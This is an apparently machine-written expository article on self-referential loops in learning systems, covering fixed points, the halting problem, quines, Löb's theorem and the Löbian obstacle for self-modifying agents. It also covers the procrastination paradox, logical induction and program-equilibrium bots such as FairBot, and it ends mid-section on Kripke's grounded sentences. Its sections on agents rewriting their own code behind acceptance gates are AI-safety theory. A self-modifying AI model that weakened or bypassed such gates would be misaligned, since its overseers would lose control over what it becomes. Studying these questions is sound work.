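# Self-referential loops in learning systems: how they trap a system and when they help

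## What is a self-referential loop, and how can it trap a system?

A self-referential loop is a process in which a system uses something it has produced, such as its text, judgement, internal state or code, as the material for its next step. Philosophers have puzzled over sentences about themselves since antiquity, and in the 1930s the mathematicians Alan Turing and Stephen Kleene proved theorems about programs that operate on programs, including themselves. Machine learning has made the subject practical. A language model continues text it has just written, some models train on their own output, and some software agents edit the code that runs them. Such loops can fail in ways that a single pass cannot, but they are hard to do without, since a program with no repetition could carry out only as many steps as it has instructions.

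### Feedback, self-reference and recursion

The term "self-referential loop" can mean either a feedback loop or self-reference in the strict sense. A feedback loop is a process whose output returns as part of its next input. In a thermostat, the heater warms the room, the sensor measures the room's temperature, and the measurement switches the heater on or off. This is a feedback loop even though the thermostat contains no description of itself. A statement or program is self-referential in the strict sense if it contains or can obtain a description of itself, and depends on that description. The best-known case is the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", which is false if it is true and true if it is false.

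Bolander (2005), in *Self-reference and Logic*, uses "self-reference" more broadly, for any situation in which someone or something refers to itself. His candidates include thoughts, pictures and novels. The strict sense is more useful for programs because the theorems below depend on it. Feedback and strict self-reference can also occur separately. The thermostat has feedback but doesn't describe itself, and a program that prints its own source code once and then stops contains a self-description but has no feedback.

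A self-referential loop can be indirect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) describes a postcard with one sentence on each side. The front says that the sentence on the back is true, and the back says that the sentence on the front is false. Neither sentence mentions itself, but together they produce the contradiction of the liar paradox. Two models that mark each other's work form the same kind of loop. Self-reference is not a fault in itself. "This sentence contains four words" refers to itself and is simply false, since it has five.

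Ordinary recursion also looks circular, but it is harmless when it reaches a stopping case. Keller (2010), in *The Recursion Theorem*, gives the factorial function as an example: fac(N) is 1 if N is less than 2, and otherwise N × fac(N − 1). Computing fac(4) requires fac(3), which requires fac(2), which requires fac(1), which is 1. The multiplications then give 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. The function is defined in terms of itself, but each call uses a smaller number than the one before, so any whole number eventually reaches the stopping case. If the definition used N + 1 instead of N − 1, no call from 2 upwards would ever finish.

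### Where learning systems have loops

The most familiar loop in current systems is the one that produces text. A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. It works in tokens, which are short words, parts of longer words and punctuation marks. At each step, the model takes in the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a numerical score. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, a sampling procedure picks one token, and the software adds it to the text, which becomes the next input. The loop ends when the procedure picks a special end marker or the text reaches a length limit. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once, and text outside it has no influence on the next token.

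Temperature controls how much randomness enters the choice of token. The software divides every score by the temperature T before it computes the probabilities, so a token with score z has a probability proportional to exp(z/T). If two tokens have scores 2 and 1, the higher-scoring token has a probability of about 88 per cent at temperature 0.5, 73 per cent at temperature 1 and 62 per cent at temperature 2. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100 per cent, so temperature zero is the same as greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable token.

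All of this is plain feedback. The model's earlier words return as input, but the text doesn't contain its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of thought before answering, run the same loop for much longer and sometimes get stuck in it.

Other loops return something different. When a model grades its own answer and then revises it, the grade comes back along with the text. When developers train a model on text it generated earlier, that text changes the weights, so the rule that produces the output changes each round. Some networks loop without text, passing a list of internal numbers through the same layers several times before producing a token. Some agents rewrite themselves. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes the common pattern, in which an agent proposes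 a change to its own code, prompt or weights, and an automatic procedure called a gate accepts or rejects the change.

Self-modification is the clearest case of strict self-reference here, because an agent that edits its own source code both reads and changes that code. Self-grading comes close when the model judges itself, for instance by rating how reliable its verdicts are. Grading a text that merely happens to be its own is not strict self-reference, because the model is like a teacher who marks an unsigned essay without noticing that she wrote it.

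### What repetition does to a number

How a feedback loop behaves over many rounds depends on the step it repeats. Three rules for updating a single number show the range of behaviours. Each rule has a fixed point, a value that the rule leaves unchanged.

| Rule | Values from a start at 0 | Fixed point | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| x becomes 0.5x + 1 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, … | 2 | settles at 2 |
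| x becomes 1 − x | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 0.5 | alternates |
| x becomes 2x + 1 | 0, 1, 3, 7, 15, … | −1 | runs away |

All three rules have a fixed point, but they behave differently because each changes the distance from that point in a different way. For a rule of the form "x becomes ax + b", each step multiplies the distance by a. The rule 0.5x + 1 halves it, so a start at 10 leads to 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and so on towards 2. The rule 1 − x preserves the distance but changes its sign, so the value jumps from one side of 0.5 to the other forever. The rule 2x + 1 doubles the distance. A start at exactly −1 stays there, but a start 0.01 away is more than 10 units away after ten steps.

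The first rule is an example of a contraction. A step f is a contraction if, for some constant q smaller than 1 and any two starting values x and y, the distance between f(x) and f(y) is at most q times the distance between x and y. Under Stefan Banach's fixed-point theorem of 1922, any contraction that maps a space without gaps, such as the number line, into itself has exactly one fixed point. Repeating the step leads to that point from every start, and after n rounds the remaining distance is at most qⁿ times the original one.

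Without a constant below 1 that limits the shrinking factor, a rule may have no fixed point. For numbers from 1 upwards, the rule "x becomes x + 1/x" brings any two values closer together, but by a factor that approaches 1 as the values grow. It has no fixed point, and repeating it makes the values grow without limit, ever more slowly.

Contraction guarantees that a loop settles, but a loop can also settle without it. Higuchi (2025), in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, considers a step that adds the number 0 to a set of numbers. Repeating the step changes nothing after the first round, and every set that already contains 0 is a fixed point. A loop of this kind always settles, but its final state depends on its starting state.

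For a network that feeds a list of internal numbers back into itself, the condition applies directly, because the distance between two such lists is well defined. For text, the condition is closer to an analogy, because changing a single token, such as a "not", can completely change the continuation.

### Four traps

The trap most people think of first is a process that never halts, meaning that it never finishes. Suppose a program tests 0, 1, 2 and so on for some property and stops at the first number that has it. If no number has the property, the program runs for ever without returning to an earlier state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* contrasts this unbounded search with a bounded one, which always returns an answer because it stops at a preset limit and reports if it found nothing. However, the bounded search misses any solution beyond the limit.

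A process that repeats a cycle also never halts, but this failure can be detected because an earlier state recurs. Any rule that involves no randomness and has finitely many possible states must eventually stop or enter a cycle. Greedy decoding with a sliding context window is such a rule, so it must eventually stop or repeat itself exactly. This guarantee matters little in practice, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 100,000 tokens allow 10^500,000 possible windows, enough for a text to continue without repeating for longer than any computer could run. The repetitions that users see begin far earlier, and counting states does not explain them.

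A third way to fail is to settle on a wrong answer. Suppose the right answer to a question is 3, and a system looks for it by repeatedly applying the rule 0.5x + 1. The system will settle at 2 even if it starts at 3, which the rule turns into 2.5, then 2.25, and so on. Successive outputs get closer together, which is usually a sign that a calculation has finished, but nothing inside the loop shows whether the answer is right. Contraction guarantees only that the loop will settle, not that it will settle on the right answer. Finding the error requires external feedback, which is information about correctness that comes from outside the system being judged, such as a test result, a proof check or a human verdict.

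Rejecting every change is a trap only for systems with a gate, which decides whether to accept each proposed change. Moser and colleagues call a gate sound if it accepts only genuine improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them. A gate that rejects everything is sound, but the system never changes. From outside, this may look like settling on a wrong answer, but the gate may be blocking better versions all the time. The remedy is also different, because a better source of proposals doesn't help if the gate rejects them all.

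### Why no program can detect every endless loop

No general detector can exist for failure to halt, the trap among the four for which one would seem most useful. Such a detector would be a program that takes any other program and an input, and reports whether the run will ever finish. Turing formulated this question, now known as the halting problem, in a 1937 paper. The proof that no such detector can exist is short.

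1. Every program is a finite piece of text. One program can therefore serve as the input of another, and a program can even serve as its own input.
2. Suppose that a perfect detector H exists. Given a program p and an input x, H always finishes, and it answers "halts" if p halts on x and "runs for ever" if it does not.
3. Build a new program N out of H. Given a program p, N asks H what p does when p receives its own text as input. If H answers "runs for ever", N stops at once. If H answers "halts", N goes into an endless loop.
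4. Now run N on its own text. N asks H about exactly this run.
5. If H answers "halts", N loops for ever, so H was wrong. If H answers "runs for ever", N stops, so H was wrong again.
6. H has no third answer, so the supposition in step 2 is false.

The argument assumes nothing about how H works. The same construction applies to a detector that is a neural network, or one a million times larger than the programs it examines, as long as the detector is itself a program that always answers. The contradiction comes from requiring H to always give an answer and always be correct. As Higuchi points out, it does not come from the ability of one program to run any other, and universal programs that can do this exist.

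If a program halts, running it for long enough will confirm that it does. This method can never confirm that a program runs forever, because one that has run for a year might still stop tomorrow. It is still possible under the theorem to prove that a particular program halts, as with the factorial function above. It is also always possible to determine whether a program halts within 10,000 steps by running it for that many steps.

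Popular accounts also often leave out that the theorem concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory. A physical computer has finitely many states, so if it receives no outside input, one could in principle detect an endless loop by waiting for a state to recur. In practice, all but tiny machines have too many states for this to work.

The difficulty extends beyond halting. Suppose a method could decide whether a program outputs zero on every input. To find out whether program p halts on input x, we could write a new program that ignores its own input, runs p on x, and outputs zero if that run finishes. The new program outputs zero on every input if and only if p halts on x, so the method would solve the halting problem. Henry Gordon Rice generalised the argument in 1953, showing that no program can decide, for all programs, whether what they compute has a given property, unless every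 program has that property or none does. One practical consequence, noted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on recursive functions, is that no general procedure can decide whether a program correctly computes a given function, even addition. Properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains a certain character, remain easy to check.

### Programs that have their own description

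Someone had to give N its own text. Kleene's recursion theorem, published in 1938, shows that a program can obtain its own text without this help. Keller states the theorem informally as saying that a program can have access to its own description.

The exact statement of the theorem uses a numbered list of all programs. Let f be any computable procedure that, like an automatic editor, takes the number of a program and always returns the number of a program. For every such f, there is a program n such that n and f(n) compute the same function, so no automatic editor can change the behaviour of every program. The numbers n and f(n) need not be equal. For example, if f adds 1 to every number, every number changes, but somewhere in the list two neighbouring programs compute the same function. If f inserts an endless loop at the start of every program, any program that already ran for ever behaves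 as it did before.

The proof takes three steps.

1. For each number x, let b(x) be the program that first runs program x on the number x, treats the result as the number of another program, and runs that program on the actual input. Writing out b(x) is a mechanical task that always finishes, even if b(x) itself would run for ever.
2. Let k be a program that computes f(b(x)) from x.
3. Let n be b(k). By construction, n runs k on the number k. The result is f(b(k)), which is f(n), and n then runs f(n) on the actual input. So n does whatever f(n) does.

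A second form of the theorem is easier to use. For any computable procedure g(x, y), there is a program, numbered n, that computes g(n, y) on input y. A programmer can therefore write "let n be the number of this program" inside a program, and the theorem guarantees that such a program exists.

The simplest use is to let g ignore y and return x. The result is a program that outputs its own number or, in terms of source code, prints its own text. Programmers call such a program a quine, after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. It seems impossible at first, because a program that contained its whole text inside quotation marks would have to be longer than itself. The solution is to use one piece of text twice. The lecture notes *Recursion Theorem* give a version in English: an instruction to print the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks, and after it the same instruction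 in quotation marks. Anyone who obeys it writes out the whole of what they have just read. In the programming language Python two lines are enough:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template under the name s. The second line fills the template with the template itself and prints the result. Inside the template, %r marks where Python inserts the stored text, including its quotation marks, \n stands for a line break, and %% produces a single per cent sign. The output matches the program exactly, though the program never opens its own file. The program uses the stored text both as an instruction for building the output and as material to copy into it. Keller notes that computer viruses and worms rely on the same ability to copy themselves.

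Other choices of g give other programs. If g(x, y) is the opposite of what the detector H predicts for program x on input y, the theorem yields a program that looks up its own number, runs H on that number and its input, and does the opposite of what H predicts. This is a one-line version of the halting proof. Moser and colleagues use the same device against gates, with a proposed update that is good if the gate rejects it and bad if the gate accepts it. The theorem also has useful applications. If g(x, y) returns 1 when y is less than 2, and otherwise y times the output of program x on y − 1, the resulting program computes factorials, even in a language that has no built-in way for a function to call itself. The theorem gets its name from this kind of application.

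Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* traces both the paradoxical and the useful results to one scheme, taken from the mathematician William Lawvere. The scheme uses a table in which the entry E(a, x) records what item a does with item x. Applying any rule g to each diagonal entry E(x, x) produces a new row. If that row is already in the table as row a, then E(a, a) = g(E(a, a)), so g has a fixed point. If g has no fixed point, the new row cannot be in the table. Kleene's theorem comes from the first case, and the impossibility results come from the second.

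The rule that turns x into 1 − x has the fixed point 0.5 among all numbers, but it has none among just 0 and 1. That is why the liar sentence has no consistent truth value and why N defeats H. Suppose an editor f takes any program and reverses its answer, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. By Kleene's theorem, some program behaves the same before and after the edit. No answer equals its own reverse, so that program never gives one and runs forever. Computation avoids the liar's contradiction by leaving some questions unanswered, which a perfect halting detector would make impossible.

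## Can a system trust its own reasoning?

A system that rewrites itself has to judge reasoning that it has not yet carried out. If its successor is to find better plans than it can, it cannot check all those plans beforehand, so it needs a general reason to expect the successor's conclusions to be right. A system whose conclusions are formal proofs cannot trust its successor merely because both reason by the same rules. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Systems that work with probabilities avoid the theorem, but not every difficulty related to it. The theorem is also useful, because it lets programs cooperate when they would otherwise wait for each other for ever.

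### Löb's theorem

In logic, a theory is a list of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them. Sentences and proofs can be numbered, just as programs can, so a theory T that covers ordinary arithmetic can express claims about its own proofs. Logicians write □P for the claim "T proves P".

The soundness statement for a sentence P is □P → P, "if T proves P, then P". Anyone who relies on T already believes that T proves only truths, and so accepts every such statement. But by Löb's theorem, T can prove the soundness statement only for sentences that T also proves, and for those sentences the soundness statement adds nothing.

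The proof needs three facts about T:

- (a) If T proves A, then T also proves □A, because checking a finished proof is a mechanical calculation.
- (b) T proves that □(A → B) and □A together give □B, because joining the two proofs makes a proof of B.
- (c) T proves □A → □□A, which is fact (a) stated inside T.

It also needs a sentence L that amounts to "If T proves this sentence, then P". We can construct such a sentence for every P with the same trick that lets a program print itself, which is to use one text twice. T proves each of the following lines.

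1. □P → P. This is the assumption.
2. L ↔ (□L → P). This is how we built L.
3. □L → □(□L → P). By line 2, L implies □L → P, and facts (a) and (b) turn a proof of L into a proof of that.
4. □L → (□□L → □P). This applies fact (b) to the right-hand side of line 3.
5. □L → □□L. This is fact (c).
6. □L → □P. This combines lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → P. Line 6 leads from □L to □P, and the assumption leads from □P to P.
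8. L. By line 2, line 7 is equivalent to L.
9. □L. This is fact (a) applied to line 8.
10. P. This follows from lines 7 and 9.

The argument resembles Curry's paradox, which concerns sentences such as "If this sentence is true, then Germany borders China". Ordinary reasoning about truth seems to prove the sentence, and therefore that Germany borders China. Replacing "true" with "provable" blocks the paradox at line 7, which needs the soundness statement. A theory that contains the soundness statement for P can take that step and complete the argument.

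If P is the falsehood 0 = 1, the soundness statement amounts to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which means that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proves this statement, it also proves 0 = 1. So no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency, which is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### An agent that wants to approve its successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in 2013 that the theorem creates a difficulty for agents that modify themselves, which they called the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares derive it for a simple design in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014). Their agent has a default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that it does not fully trust. The component may suggest another action, but it must supply a proof in T that the action's expected utility is at least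 as high as the default's. (Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.) The agent checks the proof and, if it is valid, takes the suggested action.

Now suppose the suggestion is to hand over to a successor of the same design, whose own default is no worse. By reading the successor's code, the agent can verify that the successor will take either its default action or one that T proves to be at least as good. To conclude that the successor's action will in fact be at least as good, the agent also needs a soundness statement, that what T proves is true, and T does not prove this statement.

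Adding the soundness statements to T as axioms makes the problem worse. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every action open to the successor, however disastrous, is at least as good as the successor's default. It would also prove 0 = 1. The agent's gate from the previous section would then accept anything, instead of rejecting every successor of this kind.

The obstacle arises even when the successor is no more powerful and no less well understood than the original system. Weaver's *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013) describes a machine that may perform an action once it has verified a sentence A. To save time, the machine builds an assistant that uses the same axioms and reports when it has proved A. The machine can't act on the report, because the report establishes only that A is provable. It has to fetch the proof and check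 every line, even though it can already establish that the check will succeed.

A natural repair is a ladder of theories. Let T₀ be standard set theory, and let each further theory Tₙ₊₁ contain Tₙ plus the soundness statements for Tₙ. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ supplies the missing step. That successor can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent has reached T₀ and can approve no more. Starting higher on the ladder allows more rewrites, but still finitely many. Each successor can also prove less than its predecessor. For example, an agent that moves from T₁ to T₀ loses the proof that T₀ is consistent. This is a poor form of self-improvement, and Fallenstein and Soares themselves call the repair unsatisfactory.

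### The procrastination paradox

If a cleverer logic removed this obstacle and let an agent trust its later selves without limit, the agent could put off a task forever. Suppose an agent wants a button pressed. Pressing it on any day is worth 1, and never pressing it is worth 0. By default, the agent presses the button today. If it waits, tomorrow's agent will have the same code and face the same choice. Today's agent can then argue as follows.

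1. Tomorrow's agent will either press the button or wait.
2. If it presses, the outcome is worth 1.
3. If it waits, it will have found a proof that waiting is as good as pressing. Its proofs are reliable, so the outcome is again worth 1.
4. Waiting today is therefore as good as pressing today.

The agent may wait, and since the situation never changes, every later agent may wait too, so nobody ever presses the button. The mistake is in step 3, where each agent relies on the next one's proof and no proof depends on anyone pressing the button. The factorial definition with N + 1 in place of N − 1 fails in the same way.

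An agent that uses standard set theory cannot take step 3 because it lacks the soundness statement, so it falls back on its default and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that set theory avoids the paradox through the Löbian obstacle, so anyone who removes the obstacle has to make sure the paradox does not come back.

A deadline solves the problem, since the agent on the last day has no successor to rely on. Discounting the future also solves it. If the value of pressing falls by 10 per cent a day, waiting is worth at most 90 per cent as much as pressing now, so the agent can't prove that waiting is as good. A participant in the discussion of *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* thinks that discounting probably makes it possible to prove good behaviour, but is unsure that we should want discounting. It implies that a wonderful civilisation that ends at some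 sufficiently distant date is almost as good as one that never ends, which not everyone would accept.

### Repairs within logic

The paradox also shows that unlimited trust through an endless series of successors requires theories that prove falsehoods. Suppose that T₀ contains the soundness statements for T₁, T₁ contains those for T₂, and so on without end. An agent that uses Tₙ on day n could then run the button argument about its successor, so every agent would wait. Each theory would have proved that waiting leads to somebody pressing the button, but nobody would ever press it.

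A restricted form of trust works. Fallenstein and Soares report an endless sequence of theories that prove only truths, in which each theory contains the soundness statements for the next, but only for sentences claiming that some property holds at every time, where a computer could check any particular time. "The system never destroys the world" has this form in a computable environment, because a violation would occur on a particular day, but "Somebody eventually presses the button" does not, because no day on which the button is still unpressed refutes it. An agent built this way can keep justifying rewrites indefinitely with respect to safety conditions. With discounting, it can also justify claims about its total future reward. It cannot pass on trust in promises with no deadline, which the button argument relies on.

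Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had proposed two other constructions. One, called Marcello's waterfall, keeps an ascending ladder but attaches a condition to each soundness statement. The theory can prove that the condition holds for any particular number, but not that it holds for all numbers, and this gap keeps the theory consistent. However, the theory also proves that some number violates the condition. In one version, it proves that standard set theory contains a contradiction. According to *Vingean Reflection*, a survey of open problems, the waterfall is also vulnerable to the procrastination paradox, while the other construction, parametric polymorphism, avoids it. Parametric polymorphism uses an unspecified number k to represent the amount of trust that remains. While k is above zero, an agent may accept its successor's proof, but the conclusion holds only for k − 1. A designer can make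 k as large as she likes, so there is no fixed limit on the number of rewrites. It is much less clear what an agent's beliefs about k would mean.

Weaver keeps a single system but has it prove something weaker than its own soundness. He calls a sentence "assertible" if a perfect rational justification for it exists, and he adds a rule that leads from A to "A is assertible". The resulting system proves that all its theorems are assertible. It leaves out two familiar principles, the step back from "A is assertible" to A and the law of excluded middle for sentences about assertibility, which says that each sentence is either assertible or not.

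Weaver's system can go from a sentence A to "A is assertible", but not back, and a relative of the liar sentence shows why. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L holds, then L is assertible, which contradicts L, so the system proves that L is false. If the system could also go from "A is assertible" to A, it could infer that L, being false, is not assertible. But that is what L claims, so L would also be true. Without the step back, the reasoning stops before this contradiction. Weaver proves that if the system's arithmetic axioms are true, it never proves a false arithmetic sentence, or even that such a sentence is assertible.

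Weaver's machine can use its assistant's report only to conclude that A is assertible. Its designers must allow it to act on that conclusion, and their confidence comes from a proof outside the system. The designers therefore make the inference from "justified" to "true" instead of the machine.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) finds the problem in the standard logics that philosophers and economists use for knowledge and belief. Here □P means that an agent knows or believes P. Löb's proof works for any agent that can consider self-referential sentences, knows every theorem of the logic, draws the consequences of what it knows, and knows that it knows whatever it knows. The most popular logic of knowledge meets all these conditions and adds that whatever an agent knows is true, so the agent knows every sentence. The most popular logic of belief assumes that the agent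 never believes a contradiction, but the same argument implies that it does.

Ahrenbach proposes two logics that avoid this result. He is unwilling to forbid self-referential sentences or to allow knowledge of falsehoods, so the obvious thing to weaken is the agent's knowledge of its own knowledge. This is a small loss in a model of a human being, since people often don't realise what they know. The same change isn't possible for an agent whose beliefs are the theorems of a theory such as T, because fact (c) holds for any theory with enough arithmetic.

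### Probabilities instead of proofs

Paul Christiano, working with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz, proposed in 2013 that a system should assign probabilities to sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities. Under their reflection principle, if the system gives a sentence a probability strictly between a and b, it must be certain that this probability lies strictly between a and b. The system can know its own probabilities to any number of decimal places, but not exactly.

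The inexactness keeps the principle consistent. Take the sentence G, "The system gives G a probability below 0.5". If the system gave G a probability of 0.3, it would know that this is below 0.5, so it would have to be certain of G. If it gave G 0.8, it would know that G is false. At exactly 0.5, the system knows that the probability lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but not whether it is below 0.5, so it can remain undecided. The value 0.5 is a fixed point here, as it was for the rule that turns x into 1 − x. Christiano and his colleagues proved that a suitable assignment of probabilities exists, but their proof doesn't show how to compute it. Fallenstein and Soares report that agents based on the principle face the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as agents that rely on proofs.

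In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical induction and an algorithm for it. The algorithm treats probabilities as prices in a betting market on mathematical sentences and adjusts them day by day, so that no efficiently computable betting strategy can win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited one. For example, long before anyone computes a very distant digit of π, the prices should give each of the ten possible digits a probability near 10 per cent.

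By the self-trust theorem, if the system assumes that it will give a sentence a probability above 0.9 on some later day, it gives that sentence a probability of at least about 0.9 today. The theorem uses a slightly blurred threshold, again to avoid sentences such as G. This property is roughly what we mean by trusting our future judgement, and it does not imply that the judgement is infallible. However, the guarantee holds only in the limit, as the number of days grows, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. Accurate trust in future beliefs also does not settle what an agent should do, because the agent must also compare actions that it will never take.

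In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They ask when an agent that maximises expected utility would have no incentive to modify itself. If the agent chooses its policy for every situation in advance, and the environment rewards only outward behaviour, then any self-modifying policy has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without modifying anything. They acknowledge that this result reveals little about trust, because the agent has no later decisions left to trust.

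An agent that decides case by case has to rely on its other decisions, and these can fail to fit together. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, and then chooses again. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and a mixture pays nothing. If the agent thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its other choice is red, it values red at $4 and green at $2, so it picks red, although two greens would pay more. Demski and colleagues can show that case-by-case agents don't want to modify themselves if they assume that no such coordination failures occur. But they object that this assumption comes close to presupposing what the agent was supposed to establish, that its decisions are good. They then look for weaker assumptions, and they present all their results as preliminary sketches.

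### Do the difficulties bind systems that learn from evidence?

Löb's theorem applies to a system that accepts a claim only with a proof and accepts every consequence of its axioms. A system that judges a successor by its record does neither. It can run the successor on 1,000 test cases, find no failure and conclude that failures are rare. A successor that fails in 0.3 per cent of cases would have only about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 1,000 if the tests are independent. No theorem of logic rules out trusting the successor on this evidence, even if it uses the same reasoning methods as its parent.

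Fallenstein and Soares point out that the informal argument for the procrastination paradox does not depend on how the agent works, only on sufficient trust in its successor's reasoning. But a little doubt defeats the argument. If the agent sees a 1 per cent chance that nobody will press the button once it has waited, waiting is worth 0.99 and pressing is worth 1, so it presses. An agent with a memory can also notice, after a hundred days, that the button is still unpressed and stop believing that its successors will act. The paradox depends on agents that get no such external feedback.

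Test results support conclusions only about cases like those tested, and small chances of error add up over many handovers. If each handover independently has a 0.3 per cent chance of producing a bad successor, the chance that 1,000 in a row go well is about 5 per cent. Formal proof therefore remains attractive for self-modifying systems. Fallenstein and Soares expect such systems to use some kind of formal logic whenever they need very high confidence in a property of a later version's code. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, likewise proposes that programs able to modify themselves should supply a proof with each modification. Löb's theorem does not rule this out. A proof that a new sorting routine still sorts correctly needs no soundness statement, because it concerns the routine and not the reliability of proofs. The obstacle arises when the new code will itself approve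 actions by proof and the old code has to justify all of them in advance.

### Proofs that make themselves true

Löb's theorem can also help a system. If T proves that P is true if P is provable in T, then T proves P. A claim can therefore become true because a program finds a proof of it.

A system that reasons about its own choices can make a mistake as a result. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It looks for a proof that taking $5 would bring more than taking $10, takes the $5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes the $10. Let P be the sentence "If the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets nothing". If P is provable, the agent, given enough time, finds the proof and takes the $5. The first half of P is then true because the agent gets $5. The second half is also true because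 the agent does not take the $10, and in logic an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's theory can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it also proves P, and the agent takes the $5. More thinking time does not help, because it makes the agent more likely to find the proof. The choice looks correct to the agent, since it never takes the $10 and so never learns what it was worth.

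The same mechanism can produce cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other player with 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two selfish players end up with 1 each. The game changes if the players are programs that can read each other's source code. A program might cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then it would defect against a program that differed by a single character. It could instead run the other program and copy what it does, but when two programs of this kind meet, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, so neither ever gives an answer.

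Barasz and colleagues solved this in 2014 with a program called FairBot, which replaces simulation with proof. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If two FairBots meet and the sentence "Both cooperate" is provable, each finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and so cooperates, which makes the sentence true. By Löb's theorem, the sentence is therefore provable, and both programs cooperate. The programs don't need identical code, as long as both search for such a proof. FairBot is also hard to exploit because, as long as its theory proves only truths, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Ahrenbach mentions this result as a case in which agents benefit from Löb's theorem, which ruins the standard logics of knowledge.

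The theorem can also lead to mutual defection. One example is a program that defects if it finds a proof that the other program will defect, and otherwise cooperates. When two copies meet, the sentence "Both defect" has the same self-fulfilling property, so both find a proof of it and defect. The outcome depends on whether the programs search for a proof of cooperation or of defection.

Caspar Oesterheld found in 2019 that simulation also works if each program has a small chance of cooperating without simulating. His program does this with a probability of, say, 0.1. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two such programs meet, each level of simulation has a 10 per cent chance of being the last. Let E be the expected number of levels, counting the original program as the first. One level always occurs, and with a probability of 0.9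 a new chain with the same expected length follows, so E = 1 + 0.9E. This gives E = 10, or an average of nine nested simulations. The chance that a chain has more than 50 levels is 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5 per cent, and the chance that it never ends is zero. The program at the last level cooperates and every program above copies it, so both players always cooperate.

Oesterheld's program still cooperates 10 per cent of the time against a program that always defects. With the payoffs above, the defector gets 3 in a tenth of the games and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.2, less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. Lowering the stopping probability to 0.01 reduces the defector's average to 1.02 but raises the expected depth to 100 levels.

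The chance of stopping must also be large enough for the number of simulations that each program starts. If every program that didn't stop started two simulations instead of one, for instance because it had two opponents, a stopping probability of 0.1 would be too low. A program finishes if it stops at once or if both of its simulations finish, so its probability q of ever finishing satisfies q = 0.1 + 0.9q². The solution that applies is q = 1/9, so eight runs in nine would never end. With two simulations per program, the process is certain to finish only if the stopping probability is at least 0.5.

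## Do self-referential statements trap language models?

The nested simulations in the previous section could run forever because each program had to wait for another program's answer. A language model that reads "This sentence is not true" produces each token after a limited amount of computation, whatever the text is, so it never gets stuck waiting. It can still fail, either by continuing to write without reaching an answer or by reaching a wrong one. In models that reason only briefly, wrong answers are much more common. A typical mistake is to report a contradiction in statements that only look paradoxical.

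### Grounded and ungrounded sentences

We can find out whether "What Anna said is true" is true by checking what Anna said. If she said that snow is white, the search ends there, because her sentence does not mention truth. The logician Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, calls a sentence grounded if this search eventually reaches sentences that do not mention truth and that settle whether the original sentence is true or false. Otherwise, the sentence is ungrounded. A sentence can refer to itself and still be grounded. For example, "Snow is white or this sentence is true" is true because snow is white, regardless of its second half.

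Whether a sentence is grounded can depend on facts outside it. In Kripke's example, Jones says that most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false. Normally we could check this by counting. But suppose Nixon's assertions about Watergate are evenly split between true and false, except for one more: "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true." If Jones says nothing else about Watergate, his sentence is true if it is false and false if it is true. The wording of Jones's sentence doesn't reveal the paradox, so no filter that inspects sentences one at a time can remove all paradoxes.

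Not all ungrounded sentences are paradoxical. The liar sentence has no consistent truth value. The truth-teller, "This sentence is true", has two, since it can be true or false without contradiction. Others have exactly one. For example, let A be "B is true or B is false", and let B be "A is true". The table shows whether each of the four possible truth assignments is consistent.

| Assumed value of A | Assumed value of B | "B is true or B is false" | "A is true" | Consistent? |
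|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | yes |
| true | false | true | true | no, B should be true |
| false | true | true | false | no, both values are wrong |
| false | false | true | false | no, A should be true |

The only consistent assignment makes both sentences true, but we can't find it by following the references, because A's value depends on B's and B's depends on A's. Kripke's formal method starts with every sentence marked "unknown" and, in each round, assigns the values that follow from those already known. Here the first round assigns no values, so both sentences stay unknown permanently. To solve the pair, we have to consider it as a whole, for instance by noticing that A is true whichever value B has.

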